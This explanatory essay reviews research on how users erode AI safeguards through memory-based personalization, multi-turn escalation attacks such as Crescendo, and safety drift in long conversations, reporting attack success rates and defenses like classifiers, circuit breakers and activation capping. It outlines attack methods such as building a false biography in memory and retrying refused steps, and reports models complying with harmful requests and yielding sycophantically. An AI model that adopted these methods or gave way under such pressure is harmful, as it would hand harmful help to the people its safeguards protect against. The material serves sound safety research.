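# How users can wear down the safeguards of personalized AI models

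## How assistants adapt to a user and what their safeguards are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting how text continues. A company trains one model and serves it to millions of people, and in early products two people who typed the same question got much the same answer. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalized model as one whose answer depends on both the question and data about the person asking, such as a profile, past conversations, earlier writing or ratings. Such a model can instead give a nurse and a schoolchild different answers about the same medicine, and each answer probably fits its reader better.

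The same assistants have safeguards, which are anything intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Safeguards should hold regardless of what the user wants. Preference adaptation, by contrast, is any process by which a system changes its later behavior toward a user because of what that user said, did or rated. Both act on the same model, which raises the question of whether a user can shape the adaptation, over days or weeks, until the model gives harmful help that it would have refused at the start.

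### Refusals, filters and account rules

Refusal training is the oldest of the common safeguards. Developers show the model harmful requests during training and reward it for declining them, so the model itself learns to refuse. This works well in straightforward cases. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 model kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and seldom refused innocent ones. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a provider places before every conversation, improved the results further.

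A known weakness of refusal training is that the model has to guess the user's intent from the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive answers, reports that recent work has found refusal-centered safety shallow and brittle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now trains models by scoring the answer instead of the presumed intent. The penalty grows with the severity of unsafe content, and the model earns credit for whatever safe help it can still give. OpenAI built this into all its GPT-5 models. In principle, the change should make a model harder to wear down through personalization, because a user's life story can alter the model's guess about intent but not how dangerous a set of instructions is.

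Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models called classifiers. An input filter reads the request, and an output filter reads the answer as it appears. OpenAI describes such checks running throughout a conversation with its GPT-Live voice models, where the system can steer or interrupt a reply. Checking requests and answers separately can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a filter at Anthropic that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Human testers trying to get past the filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The final version screens every exchange with a check that needs very little computing power and passes only suspicious ones to a check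 that needs more. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. All the attacks in these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't show that filters for ordinary crime are as good.

Account rules apply to the user rather than to a single reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes warnings and, in severe cases, account termination. The company also condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyzes them to catch behavior that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans. Both totals include bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on which regions Anthropic serves, so neither measures how many people sought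 harmful help.

### Where the adaptation sits

Liu and colleagues sort personalization methods by technique: some add user data to the model's input, some adjust its weights (the numbers it learns in training), and some change the training objective. Sorting them by where the result is stored is more useful for safety, because the location determines who can change it and who would notice a change.

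| Place | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The user, the assistant, and any document or web page that the assistant opens | Until the chat ends, though a later search may bring parts of it back | That chat | The user and the provider's filters |
| Profile | The memory mechanism, drawing on chats; in some products the user directly | Until someone deletes the entry | Later chats on the same account | The user, where the product shows it, and the provider |
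| Personal adapter | A training run on the user's data | Until the provider retrains or deletes it | One user | Nobody can read it; whoever runs it can test how it changes answers |
| Shared model's weights | The provider, through training that may draw on many users' ratings | Until the provider replaces the model | Everyone | Nobody can read them; anyone with access can test the answers |

The profile is the information a system stores and treats as true about a user. Memory is the mechanism that writes entries to the profile, retrieves some of them later and places them in the model's input. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a shared model.

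In lower rows of the table, the user has less direct control over what gets written, and the result is harder for anyone to read. Anyone can scroll back through a chat, but an adapter is a file of numbers, and the only way to learn what it does is to compare the model's answers with and without it.

Real systems don't always fit a single row of the table. Liu and colleagues describe methods that compress a user's history into a string of numbers and feed that to the model instead of written notes, so nobody can read the profile. Other methods train a single adapter on all users' data. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) adds a middle level between one user and the whole public, where the system sorts people into types and adapts to each type. One user's influence could then reach strangers in the same group.

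### How a current product remembers

Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August 2026, and the new version follows the usual cycle of writing, retrieving and inserting. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves topics during a chat as a list of short files. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts from the new date, even if the user didn't ask Claude to remember it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the older version wrote one summary and updated it every 24 hours.

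Users can also change the profile deliberately by telling Claude to remember something, editing a file by hand or importing memories from another company's assistant, although Claude declines to store a few kinds of information. Ordinary chat shares its memory with Cowork, the Anthropic product that carries out whole tasks, as long as Cowork runs in the cloud. A remark from a casual conversation can therefore affect a piece of work months later.

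Anthropic's two descriptions leave open how Claude picks among the saved topics. Research systems mostly do it by similarity, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, set out the steps. The system turns the new request into a list of numbers, q, that represents its meaning, and holds a similar list, v, for every memory. It then computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

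The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, which roughly means that the texts share a subject. The system places the few highest-scoring memories in the input with the request. The formula does not test whether a memory is true or whether it should count for that request. For example, a note about fitting locks will score well against a question about opening them, even if the note is false or should not count.

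Claude's users can read, correct, pause or wipe its memory of them. Deleting a chat leaves behind the memory entries that came from it, so users have to delete those separately. The owners of a company account cannot open an employee's memories, although the company's data exports include them, and the audit log does not record an employee's edits. These privacy rules are sensible, but they would also suit someone building a false biography, who could check how it reads and revise it. C# Corner's *Anthropic Expands Claude Memory to Pro and Max Users* reported in October 2025 that Anthropic had tested attempts to bypass safeguards through remembered context, and had adjusted the feature before extending it to individual subscribers.

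### Who is doing the shaping

An adversarial user is an account holder who deliberately shapes how an assistant adapts to them to get help that the safeguards should withhold. They need no technical access. Zhang and colleagues assume a malicious user who can only talk to the model and has no access to its weights, system prompt or retrieval code. The user first mentions harmless details, such as a hobby or a job, and weeks later makes a harmful request that fits those details.

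An honest user who has changed can also leave a similar record, as can an outsider without access to the account who hides a sentence in a document that the assistant reads. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant has noted that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, the assistant reads a sentence asking for short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. The sentence may also have come from a file that an attacker wrote. The assistant has the same evidence in all four cases if it looks only at that turn.

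A system that tracks the origin of each entry has some chance of catching text planted by an outsider, because the text came from the wrong source. The same check doesn't catch an adversarial user, because the account holder really did type the words and only the purpose is wrong.

Over six weeks of ordinary chat, a user might mention working as a locksmith and ask about invoices, a van and a customer who lost her keys. The user then asks how to open a lock without leaving traces. The chats, the profile entry and the final question would look the same whether the user is a locksmith who does not want to scratch a customer's door or a burglar who made up the job in the first week.

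*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published principles for its model, compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and considers the first more culpable. It acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves, but it allows an unverified reason to make an innocent reading more or less likely, and it places part of the blame for any harm on a user who lied. For borderline cases, it recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the answer that would be best as a policy for all of them. It says some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

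Suppose 1,000 accounts with this six-week record ask about the lock, and 990 of them belong to locksmiths. Answering may be a reasonable policy if the other ten gain little from it. But once burglars learn that six weeks of shop talk will get them the answer, more of them will build up the same record. The more the model relies on the record, the weaker it becomes as evidence that a user is a locksmith.

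### Measuring how often safeguards fail

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive an answer judged harmful. A higher rate means weaker safeguards. The name is slightly misleading, because there need not be an attack. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the measure for honest users in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five models the memories of ten simulated people with ordinary lives, sent harmful requests from existing safety tests, and compared the results with those of the same models without memory. Zhang and colleagues later used this benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure what a malicious user could achieve. The same harmless-looking memories can serve both studies because nobody can tell from them whether a user is honest or malicious.

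Tests like these produce thousands of answers, so another model grades them. The judge model that Guo and colleagues used counts an answer as harmful if it accepts the request's premise uncritically, follows the instruction and supplies details that someone could act on. They found that its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators. Cunningham and colleagues instead required an answer to satisfy at least half as many checklist items as an unprotected model's answer would, so the same answer could meet one standard but not the other.

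Judges also make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters on 87.4% of a sample of 600 comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 91.2%. Their judge was choosing the better of two answers, which is a different task from spotting harm, but the gap gives some idea of how noisy judges are. Random errors mostly average out over a large test, but a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict shifts every rate in the study.

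Guo and colleagues report that memory raised attack success rates by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to each model's starting rate. The largest increase was for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9.0% to 30.9% with one memory system, so about 22 more harmful requests in every hundred got through. The smallest was for GPT-4o-mini, which went from 23.1% to 26.8%, or fewer than 4 more per hundred. When the starting rate is low, a small change can produce a large relative increase. In a separate test with one simulated user, the rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, from 1.4% to 5.8%, but the relative increase was more than 300%, larger than any in the reported range.

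A relative increase cannot be calculated when the starting rate is zero. In June 2026 tests, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none of the harmful requests without memory. With memory, GPT-5.1 answered 11% to 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18% to 22%, depending on the memory system. Across all six models tested, the average rose from 3.1% to between 19% and 23%.

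The baseline measurement can also be unreliable. For GPT-4o-mini without memory, Guo and colleagues measured 23.1% and Zhang and colleagues 2.5%. Both papers report 26.8% with the memory system Mem0, and their figures for two other memory systems also match. Memory therefore adds under 4 points in one paper and about 24 in the other, a difference that comes entirely from the baseline. The two teams used different judges, which might explain a lower baseline, but a different judge should have changed the figures with memory as well. It is still unclear how much memory weakens this model.

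## Escalating requests step by step within one conversation

An adversarial user can change how an assistant responds without stored memories, because the current conversation shapes every answer. In an escalation attack, the user takes a series of acceptable-looking steps in one chat toward a request that the model would refuse. Each step goes only slightly further than the last.

It isn't hard to see why this might work. A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it judges a request partly by what came before. A question about defeating a lock looks different after a long talk about the history of locks than it does as an opening line. The model's own replies are part of that history too. Once it has mentioned a technique, the user can ask for more detail about something the model brought up, and may never have to type the incriminating words. A filter that checks only the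 latest message then has a short, vague follow-up to judge and misses the direction of travel. (Models can also become laxer in long conversations that nobody planned, but here the user has a destination from the start.)

### Crescendo and the models that came after it

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Many earlier attacks used a single message with recognizably malicious content, so input filters could catch them once they were known. Crescendo opens with a general question about the subject and keeps referring back to the model's replies, which leaves much less for a filter to detect. Its inventors compare it to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

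The researchers played the hostile user themselves. They tried ten forbidden tasks on seven models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those, the model wrote the answer but triggered a filter on the output. They made up to four attempts per task, and when a model refused a question, they usually edited it and sent it again. They also built an automated version in which a second language model writes the attacker's messages. This version outperformed other published attacks by 29% to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49% to 71% on Gemini Pro.

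Those models are old now. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) tested Crescendo and four other automated multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Each attack could use at most ten messages per request, and three judge models all had to agree that it had succeeded. Crescendo succeeded 67.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5. OpenAI's switch from scoring intent to scoring answers may explain part of the difference, but GPT-5 also runs behind safety classifiers, and the benchmark can't separate their effects.

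Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested newer models in October 2026, again with automated attackers and 159 requests, but with five turns and a single judge. X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan and write the conversation together, succeeded on 13.8% of requests against GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% against the older Llama 3.3 70B. A second attack, ActorBreaker, succeeded less often on all six models tested, with a low of 8.2% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Some newer models clearly resist much better than GPT-4o did, but the results vary widely, and even a 14% success rate means poor protection against someone who can start again.

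### What happens inside the model

A Microsoft team that included two of Crescendo's inventors looked for an explanation in the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text as it reads and writes. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. One had ordinary refusal training. The other also had circuit breakers, a defense that retrains the model so that harmful material no longer produces the internal states it used to. For a harmful request and its answer, let R be the internal state of the original model and R′ that of the retrained one. Training then minimizes

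max(0, cos(R, R′))

where cos is the same cosine similarity that memory systems use to compare texts. The penalty reaches zero when the two lists are at right angles, so that the retrained model can no longer continue from the state that led to the harmful answer. A second part of the training keeps the states for harmless material where they were.

When the designers of circuit breakers tested the defense against single-turn attacks not used in its training, the attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran automated Crescendo attacks against it on ten forbidden tasks, twenty times each, and 54.2% succeeded. Without circuit breakers, 64.2% succeeded, so the defense lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. The 3.8% and 54.2% come from tests with different tasks and budgets, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much worse the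 defense does in multi-turn conversations.

The automated judges' ratings of which attacks succeeded didn't always match the researchers' own judgment, so for the closer analysis the researchers carried out five attacks by hand and checked the answers themselves. They kept the final harmful answer identical and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. To interpret the model's internal states, they trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a state belongs with harmful or harmless text. The probe correctly classified more than 99% of single requests that were not in its training data.

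As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probe tended to class a smaller share of the same answer as harmful. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused the sharpest drop. When they replaced the conversation with the blunt request, the share classed as harmful rose significantly in every case. The model therefore represented the same answer differently depending on what came before it, and at the end of a Crescendo conversation it represented the answer mostly as harmless. This would explain why circuit breakers, which were trained on single exchanges, so often failed to trigger.

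The results gave less support to one part of the usual explanation, that models trust their own earlier replies in particular. If they did, it should matter who appears to have written those replies. But when the team put the whole history, replies included, into one user message, the probe's results were nearly identical. When the team instead hid the contents of the earlier replies, the answer looked more harmful in some conversations and barely changed in others. So the replies can help an attack through what they contain, but this model didn't seem to give them extra weight because it had written them.

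The evidence comes from only five conversations and one small model. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe, trained on single requests, may be detecting some other difference between those and long chats. They did not test whether pushing the internal states back toward "harmful" would restore the refusal, so their explanation for why the model complied is still a plausible guess.

### The argument that escalation is a weakness of its own

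The case for treating escalation as a separate problem, and not just as persistence, runs roughly like this:

1. Each message in the conversation is mild enough that the model answers it.
2. What has built up by the end makes the final request look more acceptable than it would alone.
3. Safeguards designed for single messages miss what the conversation adds up to.
4. So a user can get an answer through a conversation that the same number of separate messages would not have produced.

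The first premise describes successful attacks fairly well. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to rate every message that an automated attacker sent to two open models. Successful conversations typically began with safe messages and became more harmful later, while failed ones often turned harmful too early or stayed harmless to the end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely complied after refusing early, but attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal. An attacker who can edit and resend a refused message, as Crescendo's inventors did, can get around this problem.

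The probe evidence and a more direct test both support the second premise. The same team took conversations that had produced a harmful answer, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and let the model answer the final message again. The harmful answer disappeared in 47.1% of cases, and in the rest the deleted exchange was unnecessary. Some of the disappearances may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same message differently on a second run, but context clearly contributes to the harmful answers.

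The third premise, that safeguards ignore the direction of a conversation, holds for circuit breakers but not for all safeguards. Anthropic's newer filter evaluates each answer together with the conversation before it, and other detectors track how a whole chat develops. Ignoring direction is a design choice that developers can change.

The fourth line is the disputed one, and it doesn't follow from the other three. Ten messages give a user ten chances to get past the model's safeguards, whether they are sent in one conversation or separately.

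### Are many turns just many attempts?

If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that refuses a request nine times in ten will probably comply at least once if a user asks ten times, even without any gradual escalation. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time.

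This casts doubt on some striking results. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success for an automated attack over five turns, against 35% for one turn, and credits the improvement to gradual steering. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The circuit-breaker result has the same problem. Each Crescendo run could use up to ten turns and ten retries of refused messages, or twenty messages in all, and twenty independent tries at 3.8% would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The close match with the measured 54.2% is a coincidence, because the 3.8% comes from other tasks and other attacks. Still, repetition alone could in principle explain the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%.

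In practice, repetition helps less than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A model may refuse some requests nearly every time and answer others readily. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran scripted hostile conversations up to ten times each. With an older collection called RedQueen and the model Llama 3.1 8B, one of the study's judges counted 7.0% of the conversations as successful on the first try, 21.2% within five tries and 33.6% within ten. Independent tries with a 7.0% chance of success would have given 30% within five and 52% within ten. When difficulty varies between requests, the formula gives an upper limit on what plain repetition can achieve. Five real tries at *AutoAdv*'s single message would probably have had a success rate below 88%, perhaps well below, so steering may have made some difference.

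MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 harmful aims, also compares single messages with conversations directly. Song and colleagues had another program write single-message attacks with the same aims as conversations of two to six turns, then tried each version once. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

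That test doesn't settle the objection, even though nobody retried anything during it, because much of the trying had already happened. The team built MultiBreak by generating conversations, testing them on several models and keeping the ones that worked, whereas the single messages came from a different generator. Conversations selected this way should succeed more often than fresh messages even if the extra turns add nothing. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. For one small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's first-try success rate was 83.3% according to one of the two main judges and 26.6% according to the other, stricter one, which agreed with human raters on only 13.4% of a sample. MultiBreak shows that long scripted conversations can work very well, but it doesn't show why they work.

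### What survives an equal budget

To test the reasons for an attack's success separately, MT-JailBench distinguishes how the attack writes its messages, how it decides whether to continue, retry or start over (its control policy), and how many tries it gets. Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack as its designers intended, with up to 50 messages and its own judge. They then limited all five attacks to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts, and required all three judges to agree.

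| Attack | GPT-4o, own conditions | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, own conditions | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Most of the later attacks had looked stronger than Crescendo, mostly because they searched more or were scored by a lenient judge. ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8% from the smaller search budget alone. Nearly all of Foot-In-The-Door's drop came from the stricter judging. Crescendo's rate barely changed with the smaller budget, and its small drop in the table comes from the judging.

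MT-JailBench then swapped parts between attacks. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's substantially lowered its success, while changes to retrying and control policy made a moderate difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that held up best, base each message on the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Adapting to the model's replies may therefore help in a way that extra attempts don't explain. But MT-JailBench contains only multi-turn attacks, so it can't show whether ten messages in one conversation work better than ten separate ones.

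He and colleagues compared single-message and multi-turn attacks using budgets that were only roughly comparable, and which kind did better depended on the target model. Against gpt-oss-20b, the best single-message method succeeded on 3.8% of one standard set of requests, while a multi-turn method called ActorAttack succeeded on 40.9%. Matching that rate would take at least fourteen independent runs of the single-message method, so repeated attempts are unlikely to explain the gap. Crescendo, another multi-turn method, reached only 10.7% on the same model. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-message method reached 71.1%, ahead of Crescendo's 64.2% and the other multi-turn methods that did not rely on a specially trained attacker. Multi-turn attacks seem to have the largest advantage against models that are good at refusing single messages.

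Other controlled comparisons are mixed. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn methods, reports experiments that matched conversation length and the number of queries. Success depended more on how deliberately an attack arranged its steps than on either quantity. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where one AI agent attacks another, success during training peaked at similar rates: 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with a single message. The single-message attacker was allowed more text but wrote messages about as short as the multi-turn attacker's.

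If the arrangement of the steps is what counts, the steps might also work in a single message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which professional testers had broken a model's safeguards. They combined the tester's messages from each conversation into one message, in three different layouts, and left out the model's replies. Of the twelve combinations of four models and three layouts, six scored higher than the original conversations and six scored lower, ranging from 14.3 points above to 7.8 points below. The paper's larger headline gain of 17.5 points uses the best result of the three layouts, so it compares three attempts with one. The original conversations still tended to produce more severe harm, since the share of answers with the maximum harm score was lower for the single messages in ten of the twelve combinations.

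These results count against the idea that a model has to commit itself step by step. The single messages worked about as often, even though they contained no earlier replies for the model to stay consistent with. But someone had to find the steps first, and all 537 conversations had already succeeded when the researchers picked them up.

Wei and colleagues tested how much of a successful attack is still needed once the attacker has found the steps. They took successful automated attacks, removed messages from the beginning, and sent the rest unchanged in a new chat where the model wrote fresh replies. On average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to get as far as before. For 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 51%. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only the final message. Because the model's replies can vary between runs,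 a shortened attack could succeed by chance, making the attack look shorter than it is. The attacker may also have used the removed messages to learn what to ask later.

At an equal budget, part of the effect of escalation remains, mainly against models that are good at refusing harmful requests made in a single message. It comes from a series of steps that places the final request in a harmless-looking context, and from adjusting those steps to the model's replies. Many turns in published attacks are searches for a prompt that works, and the objection that success comes from repeated attempts applies to those turns. The cleanest test would give the same attacker the same number of messages against a current model, once in a single chat and once in separate chats, but nobody has run it yet.

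Limiting the length of conversations would probably do little to stop a user who has already found the steps, because the last few messages, or one long one, may be enough. Checking all the steps together might help somewhat more. When Ha and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, it passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the versions rewritten as single messages, so it still missed more than half.

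## Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows longer

Drift is a gradual change in a model's behavior over a long interaction, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In an escalation attack such as Crescendo, the user deliberately steers the model toward a chosen goal, whereas a user whose model drifts may only want company or help with a bug and may never notice the change. Drift still matters for deliberate abuse, because an adversarial user who learns that long chats weaken a model's safeguards can exploit this by keeping the conversation going.

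OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT. The company had found its safeguards more reliable in short exchanges, and wrote that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement gives no failure rate and no conversation length at which the safeguards start to weaken.

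Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This is the company's own estimate. It appears among the results on self-harm and suicide, which OpenAI had just worked on, so it may not apply to other harms. In 2026 OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time.

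### Movement away from the default character

A language model can imitate many characters, and developers train it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the internal states of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the internal states over the answers for every role that the model played convincingly, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

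v = (average state as the default assistant) − (average state across the roles)

The further a reply's internal state points in the direction v, the closer the model is to its default character.

The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Three other models played the user, who had a backstory and a topic but no hostile aim. The tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it furthest from its usual range, while practical requests kept it within that range.

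Distance from the default character does not by itself make an answer harmful. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Models that stayed near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, and distance correlated moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant's end.

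The remedy they tested, activation capping, stops the internal state from falling below a set position on the axis. At several layers of the model, it replaces each state h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position back up to 5 (taking v to have length 1).

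With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the harmful requests came from attacks that tell the model to play a villain, not from conversations that had drifted. Without capping, those attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still work with it. The evidence on drift itself is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, Llama without capping eventually endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress.

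### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short and simulated. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI for ordinary work. They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns. At twelve points they copied the conversation and, in the copy, set the work aside to ask the model something personal, such as its favorite programming language. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and took the difference between the scores.

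The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points for 17 of the 23 models. Models from the same company differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's did not fall. Among newer models tested in September 2026 on a smaller set of sessions, the score fell by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost nothing for GPT-6.

The change mostly came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step of the session and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth, and across all 57 sessions the gap shrank slightly with time. When a session grows too long, the coding tool replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. This did not reset the change. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, within the margin the team had set in advance for "no difference."

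These scores cover tone and stated preferences, such as naming Python as a favorite language. The benchmark contains no harmful requests, so the scores don't measure whether a model becomes more willing to help with a crime. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across the whole collection, the main judge's scores fell by an average of about 0.17 points, while another judge's rose by 0.12. The judges did agree on which models shifted most.

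### A hostile user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured harmful answers directly in September 2026. A second copy of the tested model played a hostile user, with instructions to pursue one harmful aim throughout the conversation. The aim was to get either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building a weapon. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and aim, plus a shorter experiment that explored every branch of a conversation with two possible messages at each step. Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter judged every reply. The paper counts messages from both sides, so its depths of 11 and 101 correspond to the sixth and fifty-first replies.

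| Model and aim | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell steeply over the first six replies and more slowly afterward. Repeated attempts alone would not produce this decline, because the share would stay level if each attempt were independent and had the same chance of getting an unsafe reply.

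Salmani and Lewis also ran the filter on the user's messages, and the share rated safe generally rose over the conversation. After about fifteen to twenty replies, that share was near or above half for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions remain in the conversation and influence what the model writes next.

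However, a message can look safe because the harmful part came earlier in the conversation, as with Crescendo's follow-ups. These conversations also continued after the first harmful answer, where an attack would normally stop, so some later failures may be elaborations of an earlier one. The results show that the harmfulness of the latest message is a poor measure of pressure. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they don't show length caused the decline.

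### What might cause the weakening

One proposed cause is that the instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. The suggested reason is that these instructions make up a shrinking share of what the model reads, so the recent conversation outweighs them.

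A model can also become safer as its instructions lose influence. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters and took them through more than 100 rounds of scripted, harmless conversation. At several points they inserted test questions, some harmful. The models gradually stopped acting in character and refused more of the harmful questions, behaving more like the same models with no assigned character. Gemma 3 27B, playing a vampire, answered a question about causing pain when asked at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

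The effect of fading instructions probably depends on what they did. Safety rules that exist only in the opening text could stop working, but refusals learned in training may return if the instructions had suppressed them. Fading cannot explain the drift that Lu and colleagues found, because their models had no opening instructions.

Sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user, may also help explain why safeguards weaken in long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user with no hostile intent defend a false belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of stereotype questions on which the model had given in rose from 0% to 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 30% to 55% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 41% to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In models that expose their written reasoning, that reasoning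 still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analyzed cases where the model gave in, so in those cases the model had apparently not forgotten the answer.

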